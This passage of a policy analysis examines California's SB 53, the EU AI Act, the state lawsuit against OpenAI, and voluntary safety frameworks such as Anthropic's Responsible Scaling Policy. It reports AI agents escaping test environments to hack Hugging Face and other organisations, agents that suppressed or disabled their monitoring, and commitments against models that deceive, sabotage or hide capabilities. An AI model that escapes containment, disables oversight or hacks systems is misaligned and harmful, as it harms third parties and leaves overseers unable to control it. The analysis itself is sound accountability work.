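| EU AI Office, within the European Commission | Documents, information and access to models | Demand changes to a model or its withdrawal; the Commission can fine |

None of the three state laws provides for government inspections of developers' offices. The closest equivalent will be Illinois's independent auditors, starting in 2028, though developers will hire them. An attorney general can demand documents under general investigative powers that predate the AI laws, but only after someone gives the office a reason to investigate. In California, the office serves a subpoena and can ask a court to enforce it if the company doesn't comply.

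### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or are complying with their frontier AI frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires, so a blog post or an executive's testimony to a legislative committee could violate it.

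In law, "material" generally means important enough to affect what a reasonable person would think or do. A false claim that outside biologists had tested a filter would very probably be material, but a wrong date for a training course wouldn't be.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not enough. A head of security may honestly believe that the company's servers are safe, but if she has ignored a test report showing that they aren't, her public assurance was hardly reasonable.

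The good-faith exception covers only statements, not a large developer's separate duty to follow its own framework. Suppose a framework requires two people to approve every copy of the model weights, but one group of servers turns out to let a single engineer copy them. The company may escape liability for saying that it followed the rule, because it relied on a recent internal check, but it has still failed to follow the rule. A court could consider the honest mistake when it sets the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

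The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still report incidents and avoid misleading the public, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Evidence from employees

Employees are often the only people who could know that a published safeguard doesn't exist. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a problem, or using a contract to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company who can deal with the problem.

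A large developer must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard for a civil case, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

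The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls these protections "robust", which is fair for the people they cover. The usual criticism is that they cover too few people. A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's computing clusters may be the first to notice AI agents using a message board they shouldn't have, but isn't covered because finding such things isn't part of the job. Outside contractors are also excluded because they are not employees.

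However, California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government. The cluster engineer would therefore be protected in reporting that the company had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. But the engineer lacks SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This omission is serious because SB 53 leaves most safety decisions to the developer, so a company can do something very dangerous without doing anything illegal.

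The list of people to whom an employee may report under SB 53 is also short, and it excludes journalists and outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were fired over how they had communicated with evaluators. The law offers little protection to anyone in that position, even a member of a safety team.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. But it works through member states' national laws, so it may not protect an engineer in San Francisco.

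When California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI, it asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized information each year about the reports received from covered employees, which may at least show the public whether anyone is using the reporting system.

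### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, when the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

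OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released the model.

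OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability and therefore didn't require the safeguards. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

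The dispute was therefore partly about whether the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk or only for those that were also highly autonomous. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the documents, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The dispute was also about whether the model was highly autonomous. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

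Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta's November complaint opens with the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack rather than the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the public still has no official answer on who was right.

If the state had sued, it would have had to establish what the framework required before it could prove that OpenAI had broken it, and ambiguous wording makes that harder. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, and the state could have argued for the same approach here. OpenAI would have answered that a court shouldn't punish a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. SB 53 doesn't settle the point, because its instruction to interpret the Act liberally applies to the statute, not to a framework written by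 a company.

The state would also have needed to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 made binding. The document OpenAI now identifies as its California framework dates from 28 May, more than three months after the release. If the Preparedness Framework wasn't binding in February, OpenAI would have needed another published framework to comply with the law.

The most troubling part of the episode is that OpenAI used a safety report to clarify its framework. The 30-day rule on publishing and justifying changes applies when a developer modifies its framework, but not when it merely explains it. If courts accepted OpenAI's approach, a company could write a broad promise, discover that a new model would trigger it, and explain in that model's report that the promise had always been narrower. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading from the start. The Midas Project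 replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule, which would have taken a paragraph, before releasing the model.

The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is truthful about it. This also makes a violation hard to prove, because the company chooses the plan's wording.

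### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The subpoena was part of a wider investigation that also covers other security incidents and the risks from OpenAI's models, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the attack and its response, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

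On 16 November, California sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first case any state has brought over the cyberattacks.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* began the first big lawsuit over the conduct of a frontier developer's models. Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, and press accounts name the same two grounds. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs, which outline the state's case, mention SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and lets the state rely on a breach of another statute to prove one.

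The state has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that a statement about the security of a test environment has nothing to do with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold and doesn't require the state to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The older laws also offer broader remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while the state is now also seeking court orders, the return of money and the surrender of profits.

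#### Safety claims and undisclosed incidents

The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring of its models and test environments strong enough to contain them, and that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state says these assurances were misleading. It alleges that OpenAI had removed or left out of its experimental models the protections it builds into released ones, failed to comply with its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping. OpenAI's own account is that it learned from Hugging Face, days later, that it had lost control.

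Bonta's complaint also uses a more recent disclosure by OpenAI, made in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Whether all this amounts to deception will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A failure doesn't necessarily make a promise of "robust" monitoring false, but a claim of constant oversight is much harder to defend if nobody was watching. The allegation about internal policies would matter most under SB 53 if those policies also appear in the framework OpenAI published in May, because the same facts could then support a claim that it had broken its framework. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to follow policies it kept private.

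The complaint includes incidents that the public hadn't known about. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his statement, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 attacks on other companies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of them may have been trivial.

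SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of these incidents. A loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, and nothing in the complaint's opening suggests that any of these incidents did. Some might be reportable under the deception category, depending on what the agents did. The state appears to have learned the total from its investigation, which started only because one attack had become international news.

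The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, then refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is accurate, the attorney general obtained little through the subpoenas that was not already public.

#### OpenAI's reply

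OpenAI denies obstructing the state. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees about the severity, citing a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

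Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. The evidence partly supports him. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But this is a weak legal defence, because a company can't usually excuse a misleading statement by showing that its competitors had the same problem.

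OpenAI's stronger argument is based on what it published after the attack, including technical reports and an independent inquiry. On 16 September it also adopted a policy for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". These steps are relevant to whether a court needs to order it to behave differently now, although they don't change what it said before July.

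#### The nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to unauthorized access, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. If a court agreed, the state could challenge how a developer tests its models as well as what it says about the tests, which would fill part of the gap SB 53 leaves.

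OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked a limited number of organisations and that a risk to everyone with an internet connection is too vague to count as a nuisance. It could also argue that the tests have considerable social value, since a developer has to find out whether a model can hack before it can protect anyone. The state could accept this and still say that OpenAI should have run the tests in a sandbox that contained the agents.

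The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He said the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that this depends on whether the parties settle before trial. A settlement could bring the safeguards sooner but leave the public without the fuller account.

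### Other authorities and plaintiffs

Federal and state authorities outside California are also acting. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, though Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes the coalition's aims as transparency and accountability in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Most states, including Pennsylvania, have no frontier disclosure law of their own.

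Florida has made the most far-reaching request. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, applied for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If granted, the injunction would impose on one company the kind of outside oversight that California's legislature dropped from SB 53.

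Only the Attorney General can recover civil penalties under SB 53, but on 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. SB 53 is a disclosure law and could not deliver that outcome, since it allows a company to develop a dangerous model as long as it reports on the danger.

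### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has only been able to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can send a developer a binding request for documents or information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and list the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent.

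If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that doesn't do so. These powers go well beyond those in the three American laws. In California, for example, a vague report stays vague until somebody sues, whereas a Commission official can ask the company what its model report means.

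Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a developer for answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", without having to prove that the developer broke any safety rule. A company that answered a European request the way Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas could therefore be fined.

These powers are still new. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply, so a fine within the first few months was unlikely. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they launched before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission doesn't have to announce information requests when it sends them, so outsiders may not know how often it does.

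### What the penalties amount to

In all three states, a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU's limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. The figure is unaudited. Annualized revenue also scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue for the year is lower. The table rounds the figure to $20 billion.

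| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005 percent | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015 percent | 79 minutes |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | 0.0000125 percent | 4 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover: $600 million | 3 percent | 11 days |

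On these figures, California would have to prove 600 violations of SB 53, and win the maximum penalty for each, to equal one maximum European fine.

Total state penalties depend on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. Suppose a company ignores its two-approver rule for 200 copies of its model weights. The state could treat each copy as a violation and ask for up to $200 million. The company would answer that it had broken one promise and owed at most $1 million. Nolan's report that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines over GPT-5.3-Codex assumes that a court would find more than one violation in the release of one model.

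How violations are counted matters even more in the current lawsuit. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation and held both named defendants liable, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. If the court instead counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Neither figure is likely, but the range shows that the $2,500 rate alone is a poor guide to the total penalty.

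For a company of OpenAI's size, the other remedies may cost more than the fines. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that the suit could force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has said its security work after the attack caused "great cost and delays" to its research. An order that delayed its work enough to lose it 2 percent of one day's revenue would cost it about $1.1 million, more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

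## What legal duties add to voluntary safety frameworks

SB 53 was the first American AI law to fine developers for breaking promises in their own safety policies, though a $1 million fine may be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The largest developers had been writing such policies voluntarily since 2023, so how much the legal duty adds depends on how well those policies worked.

### Thresholds tied to safeguards

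Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it had to pause. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it didn't yet know what models several generations away would need.

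Anthropic (2026) has since said it hoped staff would work faster on a safeguard if the company couldn't launch a model without it. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would draw on it for their laws. If a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own assessment, the pressure on its staff worked. The company developed better filters for weapons-related conversations to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025.

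Rivals copied Anthropic's idea of tying stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Within months, OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

Governments encouraged voluntary safety frameworks. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 American AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The companies promised to tell one another how malicious users got around safeguards and to publish more about what their models could and couldn't do (GovAI, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In May 2024, around an international summit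 in Seoul, companies went further and promised to write their own scaling policies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

Chinese companies have made looser promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but it didn't publish the evaluations. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frameworks compulsory.

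### Whether companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments, based only on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

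A zero means that outsiders had no public evidence that the company was keeping this promise, though the company may still have protected its weights. SB 53 now makes it unlawful for large frontier developers to say nothing about weight security. The law may not cover every company that scored zero, because some may never have trained a model above the computation threshold.

Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said the voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. The commitments also let policymakers see possible rules in practice before writing them into law.

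Anthropic has reviewed its own compliance. On the page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without first updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
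- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk, which seems plausible for a delay of three days. The public could learn of the delay only because the policy had set a precise deadline instead of promising "regular" testing. But Anthropic was judging its own lapses, and it dealt with two of them by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates.

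### Voluntary and legal documents compared

The table compares the framework SB 53 requires with a strong voluntary example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Anthropic's voluntary policy | Framework required by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Nobody | Every large frontier developer |
| Who sets its content | The company | The law lists ten subjects; the company decides what to promise on each |
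| Who can change it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company | The company, without outside approval |
| Publishing changes | New text by the day it takes effect, with a log of differences | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| After a breach | Internal investigation; loss of reputation; perhaps a claim for deception | The same, plus up to $1 million per violation |
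| Security of weights | At least the current ASL-3 protections; stronger ones only as a recommendation to the industry | A description of the company's approach, with no minimum |
| Biology | Filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation, vetting of exempted users, rewards for people who find flaws | A description of thresholds and mitigations, with no minimum |

Anthropic's policy is more demanding than California's SB 53 in several ways. It commits the company to publishing revisions sooner and keeping a log of changes, and it names particular safeguards for biology. It also calls for an outside review of the company's procedures about once a year, which the law doesn't require.

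Anthropic's board could drop any of these promises at its next meeting, but the law would still require the company to have a framework, publish it and comply with it. For Anthropic, the law therefore adds mainly the fine and a duty its board can't drop. For a developer with no voluntary policy, it adds everything in the right-hand column.

### The pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which omits the commitment.

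Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For example, one threshold in the current version covers models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic believes that handling such a model safely would probably take security of roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to defend against state hackers. On its own, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to share what it learns about the threats with policymakers.

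Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate its own research staff, in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's fall short of theirs. In a close race, both conditions may fail. If three companies are within months of one another and one of Anthropic's competitors has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. It would then be free to continue, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

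In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which must also cover models it uses only in-house if they pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. The reports must explain why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it will grade its own progress against, though it calls them "not hard commitments". An outside expert must review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

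#### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast the field moves, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. It accepts that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real people give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic applied its safeguards anyway as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty weakened the case for asking other companies or governments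 to act.

Anthropic might also have been unable to reach the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, on its own. RAND had described its own top level of security as "currently not possible", and Anthropic saw little interest in safety rules in Washington. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund mention another argument for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

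#### The criticism

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because it would have hurt the company. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but defends the launch will not have the same effect. They also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable.

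Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought its pledge was firmer than it was. The first version of the policy already had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second widened it to allow the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding.

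After studying the revision, they viewed it more favourably. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they preferred that it be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep. But they added that if competition is the problem, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

The defence of Anthropic is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary frameworks. A pledge to pause matters only when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had to decide whether to keep it under those conditions.

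#### What SB 53 required

SB 53 probably required nothing of Anthropic when the company dropped the pledge. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major developer to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It designated that document as its framework under SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The law's requirement to publish and justify material changes would therefore have applied to the pledge only if the compliance framework had contained it.

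Anthropic would have the stronger argument if the state claimed that the Responsible Scaling Policy is itself a frontier AI framework because it sets out protocols for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from writing a second policy, and Anthropic says in a footnote to the current Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53 elsewhere.

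The rule would have changed little even if it had applied, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day of the change.

In December, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped one of its own, largely because of competition. SB 53 would matter more for a company that preferred to say nothing, but it can't remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic said careful developers face. Only a rule that required safeguards from every competitor could do that.

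### When the enforceable document promises less

OpenAI also keeps its voluntary framework separate from its legal one. This lets a developer put its ambitions in the voluntary document and limit the legal one to what it is sure of achieving.

If Anthropic stopped paying people who find ways around its biology filters, it would break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy unless it replaced the payments with something at least as robust. California could fine the company for breaking its framework only if its Frontier Compliance Framework contained the same promise. A journalist who had read only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy might assume that the state could act.

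The law can still apply to a voluntary document. A company that advertised rewards it had stopped paying might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, or the older laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. But a sincere promise that a company later withdraws is not a false statement, so the ban protects the public much less when a company changes its mind than when it lies about its present safeguards.

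The compliance framework that the law requires sometimes covers more than the voluntary policy. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as sabotage by AI and loss of control. The February revision of its voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. Anthropic didn't explain the change, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear and radiological weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks, so Anthropic can't drop these risks from its compliance framework in the same way as long as its models could pose them. This is the clearest case so far of the law keeping a subject in a company's published commitments after the company removed it from its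 voluntary policy.

### A floor, or a reason to be vague

In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the main benefit must come from the law's effect on developers that would otherwise publish little or might later stop. Complying now takes them fairly little effort, because METR (2025) has released a model framework into the public domain, written as if by an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU's Code. A reluctant company could fill in the blanks and might end up with a better framework than it would have written itself, or with borrowed phrases that don't describe anything its engineers do.

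The opposing worry is that a company will promise less once it can be fined for breaking its promises. The best textual evidence comes from xAI, which in June 2026 dropped its numerical limit on answers to restricted questions and its claim that its security could stop non-state attackers. These changes are consistent with lawyers starting to worry about liability. But xAI had published both commitments in December 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53, in a framework written to comply with the law, so if the prospect of fines made the company cautious, it did so late. Its models had also become more capable, which would have made both promises harder to keep.

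Anthropic's policy was getting looser before any such law existed. In October 2024, weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the company replaced several exact requirements with general ones. One of the exact requirements had set the computation it would use to draw out a model's abilities at 1 percent. The company said that specific methods go out of date. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasons that few employees could steal the weights, and that dangerous users are more likely to get help from a widely shared jailbreak than from a stolen model. That may be right, but the narrower standard was also easier to meet.

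These texts show that some promises became vaguer, but they don't show that legal liability was the cause. Competition and the difficulty of testing models explain Anthropic's changes at least as well. To separate the causes, researchers would have to score frameworks from before and after January 2026 on the same criteria, and compare developers above the $500 million revenue threshold with similar ones below it.

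There is equally little evidence that SB 53 has made reluctant firms publish safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published voluntary ones before the law took effect. The law's value as a minimum standard will become clearer if one of them tries to stop publishing, or if a new company without a framework passes the revenue threshold.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has returned to voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies could examine frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the scheme as continuing the Biden administration's approach, now aimed at cybersecurity and national security.

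On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The text takes up a single page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to establish:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop them from hacking into other systems;
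- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the administration's message to the industry as "police yourselves".

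On paper, the Accord's external auditor goes beyond SB 53, but the Accord doesn't specify who qualifies or which tests they should run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves. A company could hire a firm to spend a week reading its policies and still claim to have kept its word. None of the four layers requires the company to publish what the auditor finds.

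State law could make the Accord slightly more enforceable than its text suggests. If a developer falsely claimed in public that an independent auditor had confirmed its safeguards against biological misuse, California could treat the claim as a misleading statement under SB 53. The state couldn't fine a company under SB 53 for failing to hire an auditor unless the company had promised to hire one in the framework the law requires.

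After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date. The White House did not report that any company had yet completed all four layers.

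The administration may not rely on self-policing for long. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's new AI task force, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair of the task force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the group will also consider how existing liability laws could apply to developers. Trump set up the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027, a day after the Accord's final date.
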